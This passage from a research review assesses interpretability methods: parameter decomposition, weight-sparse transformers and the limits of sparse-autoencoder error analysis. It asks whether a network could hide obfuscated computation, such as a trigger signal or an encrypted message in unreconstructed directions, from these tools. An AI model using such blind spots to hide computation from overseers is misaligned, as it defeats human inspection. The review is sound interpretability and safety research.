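Parameter decomposition splits up the weights themselves, whereas sparse autoencoders and transcoders use separate dictionaries to describe what passes through the network. It looks for a way to write the weights as a sum of simple parts, so that the network needs only a few of them for each input. Each part is a piece of the original weights, so a researcher can remove some parts and run the rest in the same architecture. If training scrambled networks the way an obfuscator scrambles programs, we wouldn't expect a search with a feasible amount of computation to find such a sum.

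### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

Earlier versions of this approach had mostly been confined to toy problems. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a small but complete language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. Its parts are rank-one matrices, the simplest kind. A rank-one matrix uvᵀ measures how far its input points along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u. The method writes each weight matrix W as

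W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the parts leave out, which training pushes towards zero. The number of parts, C, can be larger than the number of rows or columns in W, so the method can separate computations that overlap in superposition. But any matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways, and the rest of the method is there to choose a useful one.

A separate importance network reads the model's activations and gives each part a value g between 0 and 1 at every token position. A value of 0 means that removing the part should make no difference there, and 1 means that the part must stay. To test these values, the method sets the strength of each part to

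m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while a part with g = 0 may end up with any strength at all. The model then runs with the adjusted weights. The method compares its predictions with the originals using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

In some runs the values of r are random. In others an adversary picks them, using gradient steps to make the predictions as bad as possible. Removing all the supposedly unneeded parts at once would be an easier test to pass. For example, if one part adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both look unneeded, but removing only one changes the prediction. The adversary can find such pairs. It also rules out a fake decomposition in which every training text has its own made-up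 part that produces the right output, because switching on several of those parts together would ruin the result.

Two penalties keep the explanation simple. One adds up the importance values, which favours using few parts on each token. The other grows faster than linearly with how often a part matters, so a part that matters on half of all tokens receives a larger penalty than two parts combined that each matter on a quarter. Without this second penalty, a single part could combine two unrelated computations that never occur together. Gradient descent adjusts the parts and the importance network at the same time.

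### What it found in a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues split all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which hold about 28 million weights, but did not split its token vectors. The method could use up to 38,912 parts and used 9,972. On average, the prediction at each token position depends on 205 of these parts. That is about 1% as many as the 18,432 parts, equal to the combined rank of the matrices, that a standard decomposition might need to reproduce them.

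The explanation is small for each token but not in total. Each part contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so the 9,972 parts together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights. The 205 parts that matter at one position contain at most 790,000 numbers.

Needing few parts at a time doesn't by itself show that a network has learned anything general, because a network that had memorised a phone book could be split into one part per entry. But here the average part matters at about one position in fifty, which means that the model reuses its parts across many different texts. (A few parts that matter almost everywhere pull this average up.)

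The search took a lot of computation for a model this small. Based on its published dimensions, the importance network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. It trained on a quarter as many tokens, so by the usual rule that computation is proportional to weights times tokens, training it took about twice as much computation as training the language model. The repeated runs with altered weights add to this. The total is still a modest multiple of the computation used to train the language model, far less than informal obfuscation would require.

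Many of the parts have recognisable roles. In the second attention layer, one responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to words that place something in time, such as "December". Bushnaq and colleagues tested this more systematically with intruder detection. They gave a language model several texts in which a part matters and one in which it doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. After they discarded importance values of 0.1 or below, the parts scored about as well as the latents of transcoders trained in the usual way.

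The parts also span multiple attention heads, which earlier circuit research generally treated as the basic units. Several heads in the second layer attend to the previous token, and most of this behaviour comes from one query part and one key part, each spread across all the heads. Removing that query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query part had little effect. The decomposition identifies one mechanism that would look like several partial ones if the heads were studied separately.

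### How much performance the parts preserve

Small differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Bushnaq and colleagues also report pretraining compute recovered. This measures how much of its total training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss as the decomposed model.

| Parts in use at each position | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
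| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded parts weakened by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82% figure is weak evidence that the parts are the right ones, because with every part switched on, they add up to almost exactly the original weights. Any accurate way of splitting a matrix would do as well. The lower rows test whether the parts that the method marks as unneeded are in fact unneeded. By this measure, a good deal of the model's performance depends on those parts.

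This measure makes the decomposed model look worse than other scales would, because language models improve quickly at first and then very slowly. The last 18% of the original model's training computation lowered its loss by only about 0.01. The decomposed model's loss is 2.94 instead of 2.71, which means it gives the correct next token, on geometric average, about 79% as much probability as the original does. It is therefore much better than "11.8%" suggests, but it lacks what the original model learned over most of its training. If hidden structure is concentrated in those late refinements, this decomposition could miss most of it.

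For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier GPT-4 result in which replacing a single layer's activations with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE recovered 10% of pretraining compute. Bushnaq and colleagues' method replaces every layer and does about as well. But the two models differ greatly in size, and the measure depends on how efficiently each was trained.

### Six parts or 150

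Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest parts they could keep without losing this prediction, and found six. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to the next position, and the other two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six parts, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. The same six also work for "The lady lost".

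The six parts are enough to produce "her" when all the others are removed, but they aren't the whole circuit. When an adversary chose which of the other parts to leave in, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, because the six parts don't suppress the parts that make other words more likely. Repeating the search with an adversary gave a set of 150 parts, and even with this set the adversary could reduce the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the main paths through the 150 parts and didn't try to explain the rest.

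Circuits found by other methods may therefore be much smaller than the mechanism the network uses, if they were tested only by removing everything outside them at once. The larger set still has some order. For "The prince lost", the search found 160 parts, including 95 of the 150 from the "princess" prompt, at the same positions.

### Failure under longer attack

The adversary used during training takes only a few steps at a time. In evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues let a new adversary search for longer. It could still weaken only parts marked as unneeded, and it had to make the same choices for all 128 texts in a batch.

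| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The damaged model's divergence is 40, which means it gives nearly all its probability to the wrong tokens. The supposedly unneeded parts can therefore have a large effect in certain combinations.

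Some of this fragility may come from harmless noise. When a network stores many computations in superposition, the inactive ones each add a little noise, which mostly cancels out. An adversary that removes the parts whose noise is negative and keeps those whose noise is positive can build up a large error from parts that do nothing useful on that input. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to survive this, so they make the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch. But they also expect that better decompositions could be much more robust than theirs. We can't tell from their results how much of the error comes from accumulated noise and how much from real mechanisms that the method missed, and nobody has worked out how robust a faithful explanation should be.

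### Whether the parts belong to the network

Larger SAE and transcoder dictionaries tend to split one broad latent into several narrow ones, so the number of latents partly depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with half, twice and four times the original capacity. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 parts became active at least once in a million tokens, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. (This count is below 9,972 because it excludes parts that are active less often.) The number of active transcoder latents, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

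We would expect a stable count if the network had a definite number of parts to find. Runs could still agree on the count but find different parts, and the evidence that they find the same ones is weaker. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each part to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity between matched parts was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained parts. It was about 0.5 for the separate reading and writing directions, and 0.81 for the latents of ordinary per-layer transcoders.

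So the method may be finding one of many equally good ways to divide up the same computation. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that trained networks may have many faithful decompositions. A network's mechanisms would then not be uniquely defined, but they wouldn't be hidden either, since any faithful decomposition would explain the computation. The comparison also uses only one trained network, so it doesn't test whether separately trained networks contain matching parts.

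Editing the weights by hand gives more direct evidence that at least some parts are meaningful. One part in the third MLP layer matters almost only on the first character of a text emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues replaced its writing direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o". As they had predicted, the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit had limited effects elsewhere.

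Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with a low-rank adapter, a small correction to the same weight matrix learned from examples. An adapter trained on ten examples disturbed the text around the emoticon less than the edit did, but disturbed the rest of the dataset more. One trained on 947 examples caused less disturbance in both places. Understanding the part was therefore more useful than ten examples, at least on text far from an emoticon, but less useful than 947. They say they picked this case because the model had parts devoted to emoticons, so it shows that a clean edit is possible but not how often.

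The decomposition also doesn't explain how the parts interact, however good the parts are. It divides up the matrices, but a network's nonlinear steps combine the results, so two parts that feed the same neuron can affect each other in complicated ways. Early measurements, which Bushnaq and colleagues call crude, suggest that most pairs interact weakly, apart from a few parts that interact with nearly everything.

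### A test on a larger model

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) tried adversarial parameter decomposition on larger models and compared it with its own new method. It measured intruder detection on one weight matrix from each of three models, with five texts per question, so guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
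| Adversarial parameter decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| The same, with a local training signal | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Activation-supported decomposition | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder treated as a decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

The activation-supported method starts with something close to a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An encoder reads the residual stream and turns on about 32 latents per token, each of which turns on one rank-one part. Training requires the latents to reconstruct the residual stream and the active parts to reproduce the output of the chosen matrix. It doesn't require the parts to add up to the matrix, or the model to keep working when unneeded parts are removed in arbitrary combinations.

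Most of the evidence suggests that the near-chance result for Qwen3-8B comes from the adversarial method, though it could mean that larger networks are harder to take apart. Two other methods split the same matrix into readable parts. The adversarial method also did much worse than the transcoder on GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues had found the two kinds of method roughly equal on a model about half that size, so something other than scale was already limiting the adversarial method.

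The settings may be to blame. Cao and colleagues used the same penalty for importance on all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as one of the most sensitive settings and advise retuning it for each new model. Cao and colleagues also gave the single Qwen matrix 36,864 parts, nearly as many as Bushnaq and colleagues gave all 24 of their matrices combined, and trained on 2 billion tokens instead of 13 billion. However, they tried ignoring low importance values and adjusting the penalty automatically, and neither changed their conclusions.

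Cao and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to depth. The adversarial method learns from changes in the model's final predictions, and that signal must travel back through every later layer. This is plausible, but adding a signal at the matrix itself raised the Qwen score only from 0.22 to 0.24. The effect of size is also hard to isolate because the three matrices have different roles. The GPT-2 small matrix is the input matrix of an MLP, the Gemma matrix is the output matrix of an MLP, and the Qwen matrix is the output matrix of an attention layer.

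The score of 0.57 also needs some caution. Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of latents can score well even on networks with random weights, and the same could be true of descriptions of parts that latents switch on. The editing results are better evidence. Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output, chose a target latent, and subtracted from the weights the parts that most affected it. With the activation-supported method on Qwen3-8B, the change was 6.7 times as concentrated on the target as when they removed random parts. With the adversarial method, it was 0.9 times as concentrated, no better than removing random parts.

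The activation-supported method therefore finds parts of a large model's weights that a researcher can read and edit, but it drops the strictest requirement. When Cao and colleagues added a version of that requirement to the transcoder, the results generally got worse. The matrices of large models may not split cleanly into parts that survive every combination of removals, or such parts may exist but current training can't find them. This comparison covers one matrix from a model with eight billion weights, so it doesn't settle the question.

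### Networks trained with few connections

Researchers can limit how tangled a network becomes during training, instead of untangling it afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

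They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. At the same overall loss on Python code, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The researchers picked three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret.

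Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a bracket detector's output over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes, which suggests they may use a related method, although their inner workings could still differ.

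The circuits may leave things out, as the six-part circuit for "princess" did. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on short stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the search could also find circuits for behaviour the model doesn't have. In a made-up task, the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes for a similar score.

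Some nodes also changed meaning when the search removed the rest of the network. One responded to men's names in the full model and to women's names in the circuit. Drori deleted nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to their average values. Drori thinks that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. These results are evidence against the search method, but little evidence about whether sparse training makes networks easier to read.

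Some evidence doesn't depend on finding circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually. This isn't true of Pythia-70M, the dense model used for comparison.

If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes a network's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. One reason is that the pattern of connections also stores information. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, specifying which ones takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight, in addition to the weight's value. But Gao and colleagues describe these sparse models, in which most weights are zero, as extremely inefficient to train and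 run. They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones.

The models in the comparison that gave the 16-fold difference had the same loss, so at this small scale a network doesn't need to be opaque to predict well. The opacity of dense networks seems to be a side effect of using weights efficiently, as with superposition. No one knows whether a network with the abilities of today's best models could also be sparse at any practical size.

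Gao and colleagues have also tried to use a sparse network to explain an existing dense one. They train the two side by side with "bridges", small maps that translate one network's activations into the other's before each attention and MLP step. Training favours a sparse network that can take over from the dense one at any of these points and produce nearly the same predictions. If this works at scale, it would separate a dense network's mechanisms without replacing the network, but the results so far are preliminary.

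## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on far larger models than any that parameter decomposition has fully decomposed, but SAEs never reconstruct a model's activations perfectly. At a useful level of sparsity, an SAE on a middle layer often leaves between a tenth and a third of the variance unexplained. Some researchers call this error "dark matter". If part of a trained network's computation were hidden from interpretability tools, we might expect some of it to appear in this error, but the error can also have more ordinary causes.

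### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error in several open models, including Google's Gemma 2 9B, which has about nine billion weights. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs with dictionaries of 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents. At layer 20, with about 60 latents active on each token, they fitted this curve to the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

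FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · d^(−0.317)

The number of latents in the dictionary is d. Increasing d from 16,384 to 1,048,576 lowers the second term from 0.125 to 0.033 and the FVU from 0.31 to 0.22. Making the dictionary 64 times as large therefore reduces the error by less than a third.

Each doubling of the dictionary shrinks the second term by about 20% but does not change the constant. Taken literally, the formula implies that no SAE of this kind will get below 0.186, however large it is.

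But the constant is an extrapolation. A pure power law, which has no constant, can be drawn through the fitted values at the two ends of the measured range. At 131,072 latents, this curve gives an FVU of 0.261, and the fitted law gives 0.251. The evidence for a permanent floor therefore depends on differences of about one percentage point, among SAEs that also vary slightly in how many latents they use per token. The two curves differ clearly only outside the measured range. With a billion latents, the fitted law gives 0.19 and the pure power law gives 0.12.

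Even if the error floor is real, it would apply only to this method, at this layer and this level of sparsity. As Shi and colleagues stress, a constant in a fitted curve doesn't prove that no method of recovering features could reduce the error further.

### How much of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the error from the activation. They collected about 247,000 activations from 300 long texts and fitted two linear regressions to 150,000 of them. One predicts the error vector x − x̂ from x, and the other predicts the error's squared length from x. They scored both on the remaining activations using R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

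Across the models, layers and dictionaries they tried, R² was between 0.15 and 0.72 for the error vector and between 0.70 and 0.95 for its squared length. The figures for the error vector are averages of the R² for each coordinate. Shi and colleagues point out that such an average isn't the share of the total error that the regression predicts, because it weights all coordinates equally, regardless of how much error each has.

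Adding the predicted error to the SAE's output gives a better reconstruction. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, it brings the FVU down to about 0.122 at every dictionary size. Together with the fitted law, this divides the error into three parts:

| Part of the FVU | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents | Limit of the fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by a larger dictionary | 0.125 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Linearly predictable, but left at any size | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
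| Not linearly predictable | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Total | 0.311 | 0.219 | 0.186 |

Engels and colleagues interpret the top row as features that the SAE hasn't learned yet. As the dictionary grows, the third row stays roughly constant in the middle layers they examined but falls somewhat in other layers.

A predictable error vector suggests that the SAE mostly leaves out certain directions in the activations, and predictable error length hints at what those directions contain. Suppose the missing features are at right angles to one another, and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength s. Each present feature adds s² to the squared length of the error, which a linear regression can match exactly by giving the feature's direction a weight of s. Gaussian noise would give an R² of zero, because positive and negative values add equally to the squared length. The high R² values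 therefore suggest that much of the error consists of sparse features that are either present or absent.

Neither result rules out hidden computation. If an SAE left a block of directions out of its reconstruction completely, a linear map could predict its error perfectly, even if those directions carried an encrypted message. If the message consisted of +1s and −1s, it would add the same amount to the error's squared length every time, so the other regression would not detect it either.

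The unpredictable part of the error depends heavily on the SAE, so it is a less promising place to search for scrambled computation than it might seem. The error is x − x̂, and a linear map can predict x from itself perfectly. Whatever a linear map of x can't predict about the error is therefore exactly what it can't predict about x̂, the SAE's output. So the third row of the table measures how far the SAE departs from a linear map. Some of that departure is a mistake, but some is necessary because separating overlapping features takes a nonlinear decoder.

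Engels and colleagues think that mistakes account for most of it. To test their method of dividing up the error, they built artificial activations from known latents and added noise either to the activations or to the SAE's output. Their estimate of the SAE's own mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the output and 0.14 with the noise in the activations. They also trained new SAEs on the two parts of the real error. The fraction of variance unexplained was 0.59 for the unpredictable part and 0.54 for the predictable part, and the latents trained on the unpredictable part were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are consistent with their account but too small to be strong evidence.

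### Possible causes

The error could have several causes at once, and each predicts something different.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Rare features the SAE hasn't learned | The error shrinks with a larger dictionary or more specialised training text |
| Dense features, present on many tokens | Some error remains at any dictionary size if few latents can be active at once |
| Curved features | The error shrinks slowly as more latents crowd around the same curves |
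| Shrinkage | The error points in the same direction as the activation |
| Unused latents | Putting them to use lowers the error without a larger dictionary |
| Unstructured noise | A larger dictionary barely helps, and the model doesn't use what is missing |
| Obfuscated computation | The model uses what is missing, but no affordable method finds readable structure in it |

### Rare features

Language models learn many facts that seldom come up. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) notes that Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but that researchers found latents for only about 60% of them among the 34 million in a sparse autoencoder trained on the model.

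O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models only on medical text, using about 195,000 exam questions and similar examples. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than their Gemma Scope counterparts. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and disorders of taste, whereas the medically relevant latents in Gemma Scope included some for words such as "often" and "get". The medical SAEs' error was also less linearly predictable. These results suggest that much of the predictable error comes from features too rare for a general SAE to capture, although the uniform format of the medical examples may also have made them easier to reconstruct.

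The unpredictable part was larger than in Gemma Scope, so specialised training didn't reduce it. This makes sense if the unpredictable part measures how nonlinear the SAE is, because an SAE that separates more overlapping features is usually further from a linear map.

Board games provide a cleaner test because researchers know what the network should represent. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to reconstruct the board from the activations of transformers trained on records of chess games. The best SAE latents scored 0.85, while simple linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. Probes trained to find specific features of the board could therefore recover much of the information that the SAEs missed.

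### Dense and curved features

An SAE that can use only 60 latents on a token is poorly suited to information that matters almost everywhere, such as how far into a sentence the token is. Even so, SAEs usually learn some dense latents, which are active on more than a tenth of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these come from the network or from the way SAEs are trained. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, and a new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect, so the dense signals must be in the network's activations.

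Some of these signals have clear functions. Sun and colleagues found latents that track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, latents that promote words beginning with a particular letter, and a pair that helps regulate the confidence of the model's predictions.

Other latents seem to change their meaning from one text to the next. One pair of latents pointing in opposite directions appeared to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. When the researchers pushed the model towards one latent of a pair, it tended to write about whatever that latent had been tracking in the same text. For the pairs where this worked best, a language model judge found the result unclear 2–5% of the time when given examples from the same text, and 53–80% of the time when given examples from elsewhere. Anyone looking for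 a fixed meaning would probably have dismissed these latents as noise.

Curved features cause a different problem, because an SAE can approximate a circle, such as those in the modular addition network, with many latents that each cover a short arc. Every extra latent improves the fit a little. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out when curved features would use up the SAE's latents. In their model, the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the error on a feature with n latents falls as n^(−β).

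If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to the dictionary size, d. If β is smaller, the number grows only as d^((1+β)/(1+α)), and common curved features take up a growing share of the latents. In one simulation, a single curved feature took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million features.

In this model, the total error falls with an exponent equal to the smaller of α and β. The exponent of 0.317 in the Gemma law could therefore reflect either rare features that don't have latents yet or latents crowding around curves, and Michaud and colleagues couldn't determine which applies to real SAEs. In toy data where points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, crowding stopped early, so curves may not be much of a problem if real features have that shape.

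### Shrinkage, unused latents and noise

The sparsity penalty in early SAEs made their reconstructions systematically too small, an effect called shrinkage. Gemma Scope uses a newer design, but its reconstructions are still about 10% shorter than the activations. Shrinkage may not be the cause, because an SAE that missed 20% of the variance and got everything else right would also produce vectors about 10% too short. If shrinkage were the main cause, the predicted error would point almost exactly along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

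Unused latents waste part of the dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, name them as one difficulty in studying how SAEs scale, and Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary has many of them. But using them would only enlarge the effective dictionary, and by the Gemma law, most of the error would remain. Choosing the active latents better doesn't help much either. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search that used the same number of latents per token, the FVU fell by 3–5% and the unpredictable part barely changed.

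Unstructured noise in the activations could look like a constant in the fitted law. Shi and colleagues report that, in a control experiment, the SAE's error on pure Gaussian noise fell with an exponent of only about 0.04 as the dictionary grew, compared with 0.26 on GPT-2 small activations. At an exponent of 0.04, doubling the dictionary removes less than 3% of the error.

However, at least some of the missing part affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues restored either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of what they restored. But this is weak evidence of hidden structure, since restoring part of an activation also corrects the SAE's own mistakes.

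An earlier study found that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions harmed a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size did, suggesting that the errors might be concentrated in directions the model depends on. But two later studies, which Engels and colleagues cite, found that the extra harm disappeared when the random changes were more realistic, moving each activation in the direction of the difference between two real ones instead of in a completely random direction.

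### When nearly all the variance is in one direction

A reconstruction can have a very low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and still have a large error. In many language models, a few tokens, often including the first one in a text, have enormous values in a handful of coordinates. These massive activations draw attention heads towards those tokens, and they can be almost the same regardless of the text. They also stretch the activations along the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance.

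Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how this distorts the score. If the first principal component holds a share w of the variance, then

total FVU = w · (FVU along that component) + (1 − w) · (FVU in all other directions).

In a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component's share of the variance, w, is about 0.999, so an SAE can score well by reconstructing that component alone. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance in this layer but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. The total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) understated the error in those other directions by a factor of about 890.

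Across the models in this comparison, the SAEs left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. They had only four latents per dimension and were trained on five million tokens, so larger SAEs trained on more tokens would probably explain somewhat more.

The Gemma law needs little correction, because in Gemma Scope the FVU outside the first component is typically only a few per cent higher than the total FVU, and Engels and colleagues had already excluded the first 200 tokens of each text. In the newer Gemma Scope 2, the FVU outside the first component is typically about twice the total.

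In ordinary SAEs for several of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations pointed partly along the first component. Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove that component before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. This reduced the remaining error in Qwen-2.5-7B by about a third, from 33% to 22%, but changed it by less than 5% in the other models. Massive activations therefore explain why some published scores look so good, but not most of the error.

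### Important latents that don't recur

Massive activations also affect which latents look important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. They trained a second SAE on the same activations, starting from a different random initialization. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no close match in the second SAE, while latents picked at random were more likely to have one.

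For example, suppose the dominant component points along (1, 0) in two dimensions. One latent can represent it directly, but so can two latents that point along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), because their second coordinates cancel when both are equally active. Many SAEs limit how many latents can be active but not how strongly, so their training doesn't favour the single latent when there are latents to spare. There are infinitely many such pairs, and each training run can settle on a different one. Removing one latent from a pair damages the model because the other's second coordinate is no longer cancelled, so the removed latent looks important even though the choice of pair was arbitrary.

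Removing the first component before training raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Leaving out latents aligned with that component gave similar results and also made the ranking more useful for editing. In Pythia-1.4B, edits using five latents from the original top 50 never cleanly switched the model's preference between "is" and "are", while edits using the corrected ranking succeeded 32% of the time. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the success rate rose only to 4%.

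Across whole dictionaries, only 44–68% of latents recurred even after this correction. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier result of about 30% for Llama-3-8B. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the subspaces the latents span are much more stable than the latents themselves.

This instability reflects a limitation of the method, because sparse reconstruction doesn't determine a unique set of latents. In these experiments the network stays the same and only the SAE changes. The instability may look like the disagreement between runs that we would expect from an obfuscator, but it would arise even if the network's own features were simple.

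### Variance and importance

Variance can be a poor guide to what the model uses. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents for the direction with the most variance, although replacing the value along it had no effect on the model's output after the first position. An SAE trained to preserve the output used only two latents for that direction. *ReSAE* (2026) found that in Pythia-1.4B, SAEs that explained less of the variance better preserved the model's predictions when they replaced several layers at once.

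Conversely, a small part of the variance can have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues found an example in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 using a tool called the Jacobian lens (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). For a given layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream would alter the final layer at the same position and later ones. Averaging these effects over a thousand texts gives a matrix J. Multiplying the model's output matrix by J produces one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say that token now or later.

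Gurnee and colleagues then made vectors for particular concepts. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They approximated each concept vector with a combination of 16 lens directions. The combination accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

To compare the two parts, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped one part of the chosen item's representation for the matching part of another item's, for instance replacing soccer's with rugby's. They scaled all the changes to the same size.

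| What the researchers exchanged | Trials in which the new item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The part made of lens directions (6–7% of the variance) | 59% |
| The remainder (about 93% of the variance) | 5% |
| The lens directions for the two words themselves | 88% |

When the remainder was also prevented from changing the lens directions in later layers, its success rate fell to zero. Almost everything that determined the answer was in a small fraction of the variance.

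The test favours the lens, because the researchers built its directions from their effect on the model's words and then measured which word the model produced. With the lens part suppressed, the other 93% was enough for the model to write fluently and understand its input, but the model struggled with more complex reasoning. The results also come from proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

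These experiments don't measure SAE error directly, but the lens part never made up more than 10% of the activations' variance. An SAE that leaves 22% of the variance unexplained (an FVU of 0.22) could in principle miss all of the lens part, and the FVU alone wouldn't show whether it does.

### Whether the error could hide computation

If a network contained an obfuscated computation, its intermediate values would probably be hard to describe with a few latents, and later layers would need those values. An SAE would then reconstruct them badly, and replacing them with the reconstruction would make the model's predictions worse. Researchers do observe this kind of error, but rare features, dense features and mistakes by the SAE could explain it just as well.

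We can't distinguish these explanations by where the error occurs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that the error is often larger on inputs unlike the training data. A hidden mechanism that responds to a rare trigger might cause a jump in error, but so might any unfamiliar text. Larger SAEs also have high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, which we would expect whether those tokens involve hidden computation or are simply complicated.

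The size of the error also doesn't limit how much of a network's behaviour an SAE could miss. A yes-or-no signal that switches a model's behaviour needs only one direction, which could account for far less than 0.1% of the variance. An SAE with an FVU of 0.001 could therefore omit the signal even if another with an FVU of 0.3 represented it perfectly.

Even a perfect SAE would describe only the values at one point in the network. The result of a cryptographic hash could appear as a single, clearly labelled latent while the weights that computed it remained unreadable. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* makes a similar point about the Jacobian lens, which finds variables but reveals little about how the model computes them.

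The best evidence that much of the predictable error has an ordinary explanation comes from the medical and chess experiments, where a more specialised tool recovered information that SAEs had missed. The explanation for the unpredictable error is less certain, because that error could also include missing information that overlaps with features the SAE has already learned. A more direct test would be to build a known pseudorandom function into a network's weights, train SAEs on the result, and check whether the error around that function differs from the error elsewhere.

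## Random-looking weight statistics

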